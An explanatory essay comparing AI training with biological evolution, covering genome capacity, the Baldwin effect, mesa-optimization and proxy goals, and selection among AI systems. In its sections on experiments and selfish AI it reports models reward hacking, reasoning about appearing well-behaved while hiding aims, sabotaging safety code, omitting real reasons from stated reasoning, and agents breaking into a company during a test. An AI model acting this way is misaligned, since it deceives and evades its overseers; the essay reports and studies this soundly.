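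Sutton thinks it is a mistake to compare training with a lifetime. He told Patel that a language model learns from examples of what to say, which are not available in normal life, whereas an animal keeps learning by trial and error until it dies. When Patel asked whether school counted as training, Sutton replied that formal schooling is an exception found only in people, and that squirrels learn about the world without it.

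### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four possible letters at each position, so a position holds two bits of information:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes.

Patel's figure of three gigabytes is roughly the size of a text file storing the same sequence at one byte per letter. A person has two copies of the genome, but they are so similar that the second adds little information.

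The brain has some 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording only whether each one is strong or weak, at one bit per synapse, would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. A full wiring diagram would take even more space, because it takes 37 bits to identify which of about 86 billion neurons a synapse connects to. At that rate, the list of connections alone would need about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. SciTechDaily, in a report on research into this mismatch, quotes a similar estimate of 400,000 times.

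The mismatch rules out a genome that lists every synapse, but a newborn brain could still know a lot, because a short rule can specify many connections. A rule that joins each cell in one layer to the hundred nearest cells in the next layer would take very little DNA, and it would work for a thousand cells or a billion. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* describes the genome as encoding processes that cells carry out rather than a blueprint of the body. In a developing limb, for example, bone and skin tissue form first, and other tissues grow around them in response to their signals. A mutation that changes the skeleton therefore does not need matching mutations for the rest of the limb. In an experiment on fruit flies, altering the control of eye development produced fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings.

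A file of weights works differently, since each number in it sets one connection. The 70-billion-weight Llama model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, 180 times as much as the human genome, but a brain has over a thousand times as many synapses as the model has weights. In both size and function, the weights are more like a brain than a genome. The training code is a closer match for the genome, because it is short and sets up processes that fill in a much larger network. But training requires a vast collection of text, while a zebra can walk with almost no experience.

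The value of inherited information also does not depend on its amount. Sutskever suggested that evolution has given people "a small amount of the most useful information possible", particularly for vision, hearing and movement. He recalled a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions are fairly simple, so the genome may need little space for them even though people cannot manage well without them.

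### The genomic bottleneck

DNA can pass only a limited amount of information to the next brain. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He is the senior author of *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which describes artificial networks built with a similar limit. A small network, representing the genome, generates the weights of a large one, representing the brain. The small network receives labels for two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the complete wiring.

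The saving can be large. Suppose two layers have 1,000 neurons each, with a million connections between them, and each neuron has a ten-digit binary label. A small network that takes two labels as its 20 inputs, with 30 internal units and one output, has only 630 connections, about 1,600 times fewer than it has to specify. But it cannot produce every possible wiring, so performance will suffer if the best pattern for the task has no regularity that the small network can express.

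Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard types of network by several orders of magnitude. The networks that came out of the bottleneck could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training. The bottleneck also helped networks learn new tasks and datasets on complex test problems, but not on simple ones. The team attributes this to a small genome favouring simple circuits, which are easier to adapt, and discarding details useful only for the original task.

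This result weakens the argument that evolution could supply only a learning algorithm because DNA has no room for knowledge. A very small file can encode abilities that have enough structure. The result does not show how much a human brain inherits in this way, because the artificial tasks were far simpler and the compression was well short of the 400,000-fold that the real genome would need.

### How learning can guide evolution

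What animals learn in their lifetimes can affect which genes spread in later generations, even though learning does not change the DNA they pass on. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin. If a learned behaviour helps animals survive, selection favours genes that help them learn it faster or more reliably. Over many generations, parts of the behaviour can become innate.

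Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a small computer model of the process in 1987. Estep (2026) describes it in *Instrumental succession* as a pioneering demonstration in neural networks. The model has a population of 1,000 organisms, each with 20 genes that control 20 switches in its brain. At the start, a quarter of the genes fix their switch in the right position, a quarter fix it in the wrong position and half leave it open to learning. An organism gets a large advantage if all 20 switches are right, but having 19 right is no better than having none. Each organism gets 1,000 trials during its life. In each trial it sets its open switches at random, and it stops if it finds the right combination.

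A single wrong gene makes success impossible. Each gene has a three-in-four chance of not being wrong, so the chance that all 20 avoid it is

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.0032,

or about 3 organisms in 1,000. Even these three have an average of 13 open switches, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations to search with only 1,000 trials. Some have fewer open switches and do better. Averaged over all the possibilities, each has about an 18 per cent chance of finding the target, so a starting population has a 43 per cent chance of containing at least one organism that does.

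An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 + 19n/1,000,

where n is the number of trials it has left after succeeding. One that never succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds after 400 trials scores 12.4, and one born with every switch right scores 20. A successful learner therefore leaves many more offspring than the rest. Among the learners, those with more right genes tend to succeed sooner and leave the most. Wrong genes nearly disappear from the population, while right ones spread.

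Without learning, the problem would be like the earlier search for a 20-bit string in which every wrong version scored zero. If every switch were fixed at random at birth, a population of 1,000 would produce the winning combination about once in a thousand generations, and mating with an ordinary partner would usually break it up. Learning changes this by rewarding organisms born close to the target.

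Selection weakens once learning is easy. An organism with five open switches needs about 32 trials on average, so it scores about 19.4, 3 per cent below the maximum. Many switches therefore stay open for a long time. The model also assumes that the target never changes. If the target changed every few generations, fixed genes would often be wrong, and organisms with more open switches would do better.

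### Weights and the inheritance of acquired traits

Inheritance in Hinton and Nowlan's model is strictly Darwinian. An organism that learns the right setting for a switch still passes on a gene that leaves the switch open, so its offspring has to search again. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, writing before Darwin, believed that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life. If that were true in the model, a successful learner that reproduced without a mate would have offspring born with all 20 switches right, a change that takes many generations through the Baldwin effect.

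In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann argued that the cells that produce eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of the body, so offspring do not inherit changes to the body. Biologists have since found some exceptions, such as chemical marks on DNA that pass to offspring, but no known mechanism transfers what an animal has learned, stored in its synapses, into the sequence of its genes.

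AI developers can easily pass on what a model has learned. Suppose a developer trains a model on medical questions, copies the file, and trains the copy on law. The copy starts with everything the original learned from its medical training. That training is part of the original's lifetime but part of the copy's inheritance. The file does not separate inherited weights from acquired ones, so what counts as innate depends on when an observer takes the model's lifetime to begin. This is why the weights can be compared to a genome in one case and a brain in another.

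Sutton considers the ability to pass on learned knowledge directly one of the main advantages of digital minds. Each child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but an AI could do it once and its successors could start with what it learned. He expects this to matter much more than learning from people does.

Estep applies the Lamarckian comparison to pretraining itself. Words that people often choose are common in the training text, so those choices become part of the model's structure. This is a looser use of the idea, because the people who wrote the text are not the model's parents in a line of similar systems, and human culture already passes on acquired knowledge in much the same way. Estep also says pretraining loosely fits the Baldwin effect, since something people learned becomes a kind of innate knowledge in the AI. But the effect in Hinton and Nowlan's model comes from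 selection for faster learners, which pretraining lacks.

Inheriting acquired changes also has drawbacks. Training a network on a new task can destroy what it learned before, because the new loss doesn't reward keeping old abilities. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* calls this "destructive adaptation" rather than the usual "catastrophic forgetting", and notes that the simplest remedy, training on stored old examples alongside the new ones, needs more and more memory as the system keeps learning. An animal's genes don't have this problem. For example, a zebra that learns to fear something harmless does not pass a gene for that fear to its foal.

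Sutton sees a similar danger in combining what many copies of an AI have learned. He told Patel that material from elsewhere could contain viruses or take over the mind that absorbs it. Merging would therefore need some way to check incoming material, and much of the time saved could be lost if checking it took as long as learning it again.

Developers do not always use the Lamarckian route. A company can pass on acquired traits in one project and start the next from random weights, so that the new model inherits only code and data, as in Byrnes's mapping. Conversations with users usually do not change the weights unless the developer later trains on those conversations.

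### What each mapping predicts

Some people expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities because they liken training to evolution. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, and people then built civilisation in a tiny fraction of that time by learning. If training is like evolution, it might also create a learner inside the model that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them. AI researcher Quintin Pope replies in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution.

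The difference in inheritance supports him. For most of life's history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Human culture allowed learning to accumulate, which could produce a leap in abilities even if individual brains had barely changed. Training already builds on what a model learned in earlier steps, so it has no equivalent loss to correct. In-context learning is an exception, since most of it disappears when a conversation ends. If models began to keep and share a large part of what they learned while working, they might gain abilities quickly for a similar reason.

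Anyone who compares training with a lifetime has reason to expect progress from people designing better learning algorithms and from systems that keep learning after release. Byrnes thinks an AGI will probably update its knowledge while working on a problem and use what it learns in the rest of the task. He did not regard GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as learning in this way. In-context learning has since become a stronger challenge to his view. Patel told Karpathy in 2025 that models seemed most intelligent when they noticed a mistake and changed their approach within a conversation. People designed the transformer and gradient descent, but nobody wrote the procedure a model uses to do this, so to that extent an automated search has found a learning algorithm.

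Sutskever also expects better learning methods to matter most. People learn to program reliably, although programming is too recent for evolution to have prepared them for it specifically. He infers that people have a better general way of learning, which researchers may be able to reproduce. An AI with this ability might start work like an eager and very intelligent 15-year-old, knowing little about any profession but able to learn all of them. The inference is uncertain because programming could draw on abilities for language or planning that evolved for other purposes.

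If pretraining is like evolution in that its useful product is an ability to learn, much of the knowledge a model stores may be unnecessary. Karpathy told Patel that relying on knowledge is probably holding models back, and that researchers should try to remove some of it while keeping what he calls a cognitive core. One test is whether a model with far fewer memorised facts still solves unfamiliar problems well when given the necessary information, as the proposal predicts it should. If its reasoning got worse as researchers removed the facts, the separation between inherited ability and acquired knowledge would be less useful for AI than the comparison with evolution implies.

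Sutton doubts that pretraining on human text is the right starting point. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, just as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human games, surpassed an earlier version that had used them. Karpathy replies that animals are weak evidence for a system that learns everything from scratch, because evolution gives animals much of their ability before they are born.

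## Genes built brains with other aims: does AI follow the pattern?

Animals are born with likes and dislikes, and what they like does not always help them leave offspring. People enjoy sex while using contraception, for example. Many writers on AI safety treat this as a warning. In their analogy, genes are to brains as people are to AI systems. Natural selection produced thinking creatures that now pursue their own aims, and machines that people build to think might do the same.

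### Programmers who cannot intervene

Dawkins compared genes to programmers in *The Selfish Gene*. Genes work by controlling which proteins cells make, and building a body this way takes weeks or months. A gazelle has to dodge a cheetah within a fraction of a second. Genes are therefore like someone who writes a chess program, who can supply openings and general advice but cannot help once the game has started. Dawkins also compared genes to the aliens in *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction story by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. The aliens live about 200 light-years away, too far for a conversation, so they broadcast instructions for a computer that can act for them on Earth.

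A brain that learns needs some standard for what to learn. In Dawkins's account, genes provide one by making some experiences rewarding, such as a sweet taste, an orgasm or a child's smile, and others unpleasant, such as pain or nausea. The animal then repeats whatever brings the rewards. Dawkins noted that this arrangement makes no allowance for saccharin or masturbation, or for the harm sugar does where it is plentiful. If genes went on handing decisions over to brains, he thought, they would end up giving a single instruction: "do whatever you think best to keep us alive". No species had reached that point. (Genes do not literally instruct anything. The talk of programmers is shorthand for the fact that animals with useful likes and dislikes left more offspring.)

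Dennett turned a similar picture into a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You could put the capsule in a fixed building with a good energy supply, as a plant stays where it has rooted, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and perhaps form alliances with robots that protect other sleepers. Since you can't advise it, it also has to set its own intermediate goals, some of which may take a century to carry out. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you.

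Dennett used the robot to make a point about meaning, not safety. Some philosophers held that a machine's purposes are borrowed from its makers, while human purposes are original. Dennett replied that human purposes must then be borrowed too, since natural selection designed people as machines for preserving genes. He acknowledged one large difference: an engineer with foresight designs the robot. The engineer could also test the robot before going to sleep.

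His view also makes it hard to say what a product of selection is for. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. One can say that its eye wrongly signalled a fly, or correctly signalled a small dark moving patch. Where frogs evolved, flies and small dark moving patches usually went together, so the history of selection may not favour either description. Dennett holds that when more than one interpretation is well supported, there is no fact about which is right. A similar problem arises in AI when a system could have learned either of two goals and its training did not distinguish between them.

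### The argument from proxies

A proxy is something that usually goes along with a target and is easier to detect or pursue. The argument about AI runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies than their rivals.
2. The brains that resulted came to want proxies for this, such as sex and sweet food.
3. New conditions separated the proxies from the result. Contraception allows sex without children, and sucralose, an artificial sweetener, gives sweetness without energy. People went on pursuing the proxies.
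4. Training an AI system also keeps whatever changes improve a measured result.
5. A trained system may therefore want something other than the result its developers measured, and the difference may stay hidden until conditions change.

Here, a system wants something if it tends to act in ways that bring it about, even when circumstances vary. The argument does not depend on AI systems having feelings.

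Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, although people optimized its shape to keep liquid in. Gradient descent, the base optimizer, searches for weights that do well on a base objective such as the loss. If the resulting network also searches through plans, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses to score them is its mesa-objective. Training responds only to performance, so any mesa-objective that produces good performance on the training data can survive. Inner alignment is their term for the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective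 that captures what people want.

They also explain why proxies are likely. A baby whose only aim was to spread its genes would have to work out, when it stubbed its toe, that injuries lower its chance of growing up and having children. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Pain is also easier to build in, because the brain receives signals from the toe but none about its future descendants. A proxy that takes little computation and is simple to represent could have the same advantages in a neural network. This reasoning does not depend on evolution, but it is weaker where the real target is as easy to represent as the proxy.

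Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a much stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a chatbot called Mink, whose developers train it to delight users so that they keep paying. If Mink wants exactly to delight users and becomes powerful, it might keep people drugged or caged so that they are easy to delight. If its wants relate to its training more as birth control relates to reproduction, it might prefer artificial conversation partners that never get sad. If the link is as indirect as that between sucralose and energy, its favourite conversations might be strings of text that look like nonsense to people but produce the right patterns inside the network.

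Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer these stories as predictions, but they do predict that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to foresee and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that an AI that didn't care about people and used the world's resources for its own ends would tend to kill people as a side effect, even if it wasn't hostile to them.

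The five steps support the claim that AI "may" end up with other aims far better than the claim that it "almost certainly will". Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another, but it is a single case and gives no estimate of how often training would do the same or how large the difference would be. Replying to CuriousApe11, Byrnes made only the weaker claim, that a model trained on some reward will not necessarily aim to maximise it or even know what it is. He considered evolution a perfectly fine example of this, but added that anyone who finds the comparison misleading can use other examples.

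### What selection favours and what people understand

The claim that natural selection favoured gene-spreading needs qualifying, because selection favours genes that increase relative to their rivals, which is different from maximising the number of copies. If carriers of a gene leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, the gene spreads until it is universal, even if it also lowers everyone's reproduction in proportion to how common it is. If that reduction reaches 20 per cent once everybody carries the gene, each individual then leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before the gene appeared. A population that had been steady then shrinks by 16 per cent per generation, and selection does not stop the decline.

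Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI safety, objected in 2023 that fitness depends on surroundings and rivals, so it measures how strongly selection acts and is not a target that selection aims at. He is correct, but the argument from proxies can still hold, because it requires only a process that selects variants by one measure and produces creatures that care about something else.

A larger difference is what the products of each process can understand. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on LessWrong, points out that the human genome contains no concept of genetic fitness and that people took thousands of years to develop one. Selection could not make people desire genetic fitness when their brains had no concept of it. A language model can already explain genetic fitness and describe fairly well what people want from an AI.

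But understanding an aim is different from having it. Soares made this point in an earlier version of the argument, which *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry, without knowing what eating did for their genes. When people became able to reason about genes, they invented condoms rather than choosing meals and partners to benefit their genes. The reply on LessWrong accepts that a model could memorise a statement of good values and still play a character who ignores it. The reply is optimistic because some models recognise when a user in distress has formed an irrational belief and gently question it, which shows that training can connect a concept with behaviour. The most common failure is agreeing with the user's delusion, which the reply attributes to a training objective that also rewards pleasing people.

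### Whether evolution ever trained a brain

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope also disputes the premise that new conditions revealed a gap between training and behaviour. He argues that evolution shaped a way of learning, as in Byrnes's mapping, rather than training brains in the ancestral environment and then releasing them into the modern one. A hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller result from two training runs of the same kind of system on different data, so it isn't surprising that they want different things. Testing for such a gap in AI would mean moving one finished model from familiar conditions to unfamiliar ones.

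Pope also compares the number of learning steps in brains and in evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the gene pool once. To repeat evolution's failure for the same reasons, a developer would have to build a learner inside the system whose rewards took no account of human values, give it around a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, because it would be a bad way to build AI even if capability were the only goal.

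One reply is that the issue is genes carrying over from one environment to another, not how closely evolution controlled each brain. Human genes, including those that make sweetness and sex rewarding, spread because of their effects in ancestral conditions, but in new conditions the same genes lead to behaviour that selection would not have favoured there. This reply is fair if training corresponds to evolution, but weaker if training corresponds to an individual's lifetime.

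Contraception also fits Pope's description only partly. The pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many of the women who then used it had grown up without it, so the same brain that had developed without the pill encountered it in adulthood. But their brains had never learned from a signal about how many descendants they would have. They had learned from rewards such as affection, pleasure and approval, which the women went on pursuing. The example does show a gap between having descendants and what people pursue, but that gap arose when selection produced those particular rewards, before any individual began to learn. AI developers do something comparable when they choose a reward that is easy to measure in place of what they want.

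In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope also argues that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream, because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas AI developers can penalise a model for doing things they don't want. This is an advantage, but only for behaviour that developers can produce and recognise during training. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the worst preferences would cause no trouble at that stage. A chatbot that would replace its users if it could might look the same as one that likes them, because neither is able to replace them. Developers would then have no reason to train the preference away.

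The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a powerful AI's options would differ from those it had in training. If capabilities grow in steps, developers can add new situations to the training data as each becomes possible, but they cannot do this if a system gains many new options at once.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's more sweeping claim that once we understand the mechanism behind a sudden leap in human abilities, and see that AI development lacks it, we have no reason to cite evolution when forecasting AI's progress. The response says that this standard would rule out most arguments that predict one case from similar ones. It would rule out many loose comparisons, but a forecaster who knows why one bridge fell should check the next for the same fault rather than simply count collapses. Pope's standard is too strict only if human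 evolution also illustrates some more general cause. Hubinger and colleagues' reasons for expecting proxies may identify such a cause, because they apply to any learner with limited computation.

### Human numbers as evidence of success

Jacob Cannell, another LessWrong writer, accepts the comparison with evolution but draws the opposite lesson, that evolution solved its alignment problem. He counts humans as more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by copies of their genes. The figure is reasonable, since there are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. The evolutionary counterpart of the feared AI outcome, human extinction, would be a species so clever that it stopped reproducing. That hasn't happened to humans, and nobody has found the ruins of earlier species that died out this way.

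Cannell also thinks critics should look at the population rather than at individuals. Many people have no children, but evolution produced several motives that favor reproduction. People want sex, love their children and sometimes care about continuing a family line. If the other motives too often failed to lead to children, people who consciously wanted descendants would become a larger share of the population.

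Cannell's critics reply that he has picked an impressive outcome and then called it the target. Selection acts mostly through relative frequency, they argue, and by that measure people pass up opportunities to spread their genes. A man could easily have dozens of genetic children by donating sperm, but few men do. Cannell answers that falling short of the maximum is not failure. The world's richest people each own well under 1 per cent of its wealth, yet they have succeeded in becoming rich. He is also arguing against fears of extinction, not of a future that is merely less good than it could have been.

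That is a reasonable defence of Cannell's standard, but the result then depends on when one counts. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, women in more than half of all countries have on average fewer than 2.1 children, roughly the number that keeps a population level without migration. Selection might eventually reverse the decline by favouring people who want large families, though this would take many generations. Successor accounts describe a much worse result for human genes. If machines took over as Moravec forecast, human brains would have caused that result by building the machines. Cannell's figure can show that genes have benefited from brains so far, but someone who accepts Moravec's forecast cannot also cite the figure as proof that brains stayed aligned with genes.

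The absence of ruins is also weak evidence. As far as anyone knows, only one species on Earth has developed advanced technology, so there has been only one opportunity for this kind of failure, and that opportunity has not ended.

### Dogs as a closer comparison

Unlike natural selection, AI training is directed by people, who decide what to reward. The LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compares training with dog breeding. Over some ten thousand years with people, dogs acquired strong hormonal responses to human faces, and smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves have. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and many of the exceptions come from breeders who selected for aggression. Asking whether dogs maximise their genetic fitness would miss what the breeders were selecting for.

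Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, extended the comparison to more intelligent creatures by imagining a programme to breed humans for friendliness, carefully run by the smartest of the currently friendly ones. He thought this would plausibly work until the humans it bred were far beyond current human abilities. The breeders would keep checking friendliness as intelligence rose, a safeguard that a programme selecting for intelligence first might not have.

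Friendliness at one level of ability is also weak evidence of friendliness at a much higher one. In the LessWrong reply's example, superintelligent dogs that love having owners might build new owners who play with them more and never leave the house, then neglect or even remove the old ones. The example parallels Mink's story and shows that breeding does not avoid the problem of proxies. Breeding does change who can correct them, since a breeder who sees a puppy growl at a child can decide not to breed from it.

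Training gives developers finer control than breeders have, because gradient descent adjusts each weight without relying on chance mutations. Developers also choose the rewards, while parents cannot choose what a child's brain rewards, which sometimes includes cruelty or lying. But finer control is useful only if developers reward the right behaviour, because training reinforces a mistake in the reward just as efficiently.

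### Experiments on learned goals

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, one character promises empirical evidence and then brings up the evolution of human intelligence. The other complains that she expected evidence about AI, such as papers on which solutions gradient descent tends to find. Some such evidence now exists.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained a program to play a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When the team put it elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in even a small percentage of the training levels made the failure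 much less common. This supports both the argument from proxies and Pope's reply, because training produced a proxy and the developers could correct it once they knew to separate the coin from the end of the level.

Newer experiments study language models that can earn rewards by cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through extra training on documents that described them. They then gave it reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the automatic tests had loopholes. For example, a program could stop early and report success before the tests had checked anything.

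The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to these tasks. When the team asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks where it used tools.

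One simple remedy was to change the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Rewarding the same behaviour therefore had very different effects depending on what the instructions implied about it. Human evolution gives no reason to expect this, because natural selection has no equivalent of these instructions.

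How closely this matches the argument from proxies depends on what the reward corresponds to. If it corresponds to a sweet taste, the cheating model resembles someone drinking diet cola, since both get the reward without the benefit it stood for. If it corresponds to the number of gene copies, the cheating model succeeds completely, unlike a person who uses contraception. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the cheating is a failure of outer alignment, because the tests rewarded something the developers did not want. Only the sabotage and concealment suggest that the model had also picked up aims that nobody had rewarded.

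The team made cheating easier to learn than usual by describing the tricks and selecting tasks where they worked, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary training goes wrong. They are better evidence about cause and effect, because the team could retrain the same starting model with one sentence changed, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with contraception available from the start.

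A model's goals are harder to discover than its behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, trained a model in six artificial settings where each question came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer and the model was rewarded for giving that answer. It learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings its written reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. A model's stated reasons can therefore omit the main one, so asking it about its goals is not enough. Its choices are better evidence when two possible goals would lead it to act differently, as they were for the program that ran past the coin.

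Outside such experiments, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

All of this concerns systems that people can still observe and retrain, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest claim is about systems too powerful for that. Experiments on weaker models can still provide evidence about the claim. Researchers could train a series of increasingly capable models on the same imperfect reward, give each one new options after training, and measure how far its choices depart from what its developers wanted. If the departures shrank as the models came to understand the developers' intentions better, that would count against the claim, though a model capable enough to recognise the test might change its behaviour in response.

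## Natural selection among AI systems

Training can give a single AI system aims that nobody chose, and natural selection could also act on AI systems as a group. The geneticist Lewontin listed the conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in this respect. Any group that meets these conditions is a Darwinian population.

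Commercial AI models seem to meet the conditions for natural selection easily. Companies offer different models, customers use some far more than others, and developers build new models on the ones that did well. But breakfast cereals meet the same conditions and nobody expects them to evolve a drive for survival, so meeting the conditions shows only that selection can happen, not what it will produce.

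### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use scales from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations to separate typical cases of natural selection from marginal ones. In a typical case, variation is plentiful, and inheritance is accurate but not perfect. Small changes usually have small effects on fitness, so a population can improve step by step. Success depends more on an individual's features than on luck. Marginal cases fall short on at least one scale. For example, empires grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses multiply without varying. Boudry and Friederich also ask whether lines of descent stay separate, and they give most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process.

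| Population | New variants | Inheritance | What success depends on | Who controls copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Blind mutation, plus genes from other cells | Accurate, mostly from one parent cell | Largely the cell's own genes | Nobody |
| Pedigree dogs | Blind mutation and the mixing of two parents' genes | Accurate, from two parents | What breeders like | Breeders |
| Computer viruses | Usually none until a person writes a new version, though some alter their own code | Exact or nearly so | How well the program spreads and avoids detection | The running program |
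| Commercial AI models | Changes that engineers choose, and the results of training | Exact for a copied file, loose for a rebuilt design | Ability, along with price, marketing and access to chips | Companies, or anyone who has the weights if a company publishes them |

AI developers borrow heavily from one another, which mixes their systems' lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich think this makes AI less subject to natural selection. There is reason to doubt that such borrowing makes AI safer, because bacteria often take up genes from other cells, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread.

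Dogs and computer viruses differ most in who controls the copying. Dogs vary and pass on their differences, but breeders choose which ones reproduce. A computer virus spreads without permission, though it seldom adapts unless somebody rewrites it. Commercial AI models are currently closer to dogs because people control their copying, although engineers also choose many of the variations.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

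In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

To support the premise about AI development, he argues that AI will meet Lewontin's conditions. Users want different things, so there will be many kinds of agent. Developers copy and modify earlier agents, and even an agent trained from scratch reuses older designs and data. Agents that are useful, or merely seem useful, will spread further. He compares this to web browsers, where Chrome added features that users liked, Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft based its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

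People made all the choices in the browser example, but Hendrycks expects competition to push them out of the process. In his illustration, a company's AI produces advertisements from detailed instructions for a year without problems, so the company starts asking it for whole campaigns. Such open-ended tasks give companies a reason to hand AI systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose to those that don't, and once AI systems develop their own successors, people have little influence over what the next generation is like.

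His evidence about selfishness comes from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would lose out. Selfishness in this sense is behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others. It requires no intention, so an AI that leaves someone jobless can count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds the example of an AI that reduces human control by helping people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand.

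Selfishness of this kind need not involve deception or power-seeking, since tractors also left farm workers jobless. Hendrycks gives a separate reason to expect deception and power-seeking. He compares an agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught breaking it. He expects the second agent to do better because it has all of the first agent's options and some extra ones.

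Whether rule-breaking spreads among AI agents depends on how often people notice it. Suppose breaking the rules wins an agent 5 per cent more business in each generation, but customers drop the rule-breakers they discover. If they drop one in ten each generation, the ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 per generation, and rule-breakers dwindle. If they drop only one in fifty, the factor is 1.029, and the ratio doubles about every 24 generations.

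Natural selection can also produce helpfulness. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who may help them in return. Hendrycks argues that neither mechanism is likely to protect people from AI systems that surpass them in every kind of thinking. Such systems would not be related to people and might gain little from people's help.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" between his premises. The conditions cover any kind of selection, including breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses the winners.

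Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Dog breeders often kill aggressive animals or stop them breeding, so in many breeds selection favours gentleness and obedience. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions but has the opposite result to the one Hendrycks predicts. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

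Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for how well they kill, as some breeders selected dogs for aggression. The argument from domestication shows only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

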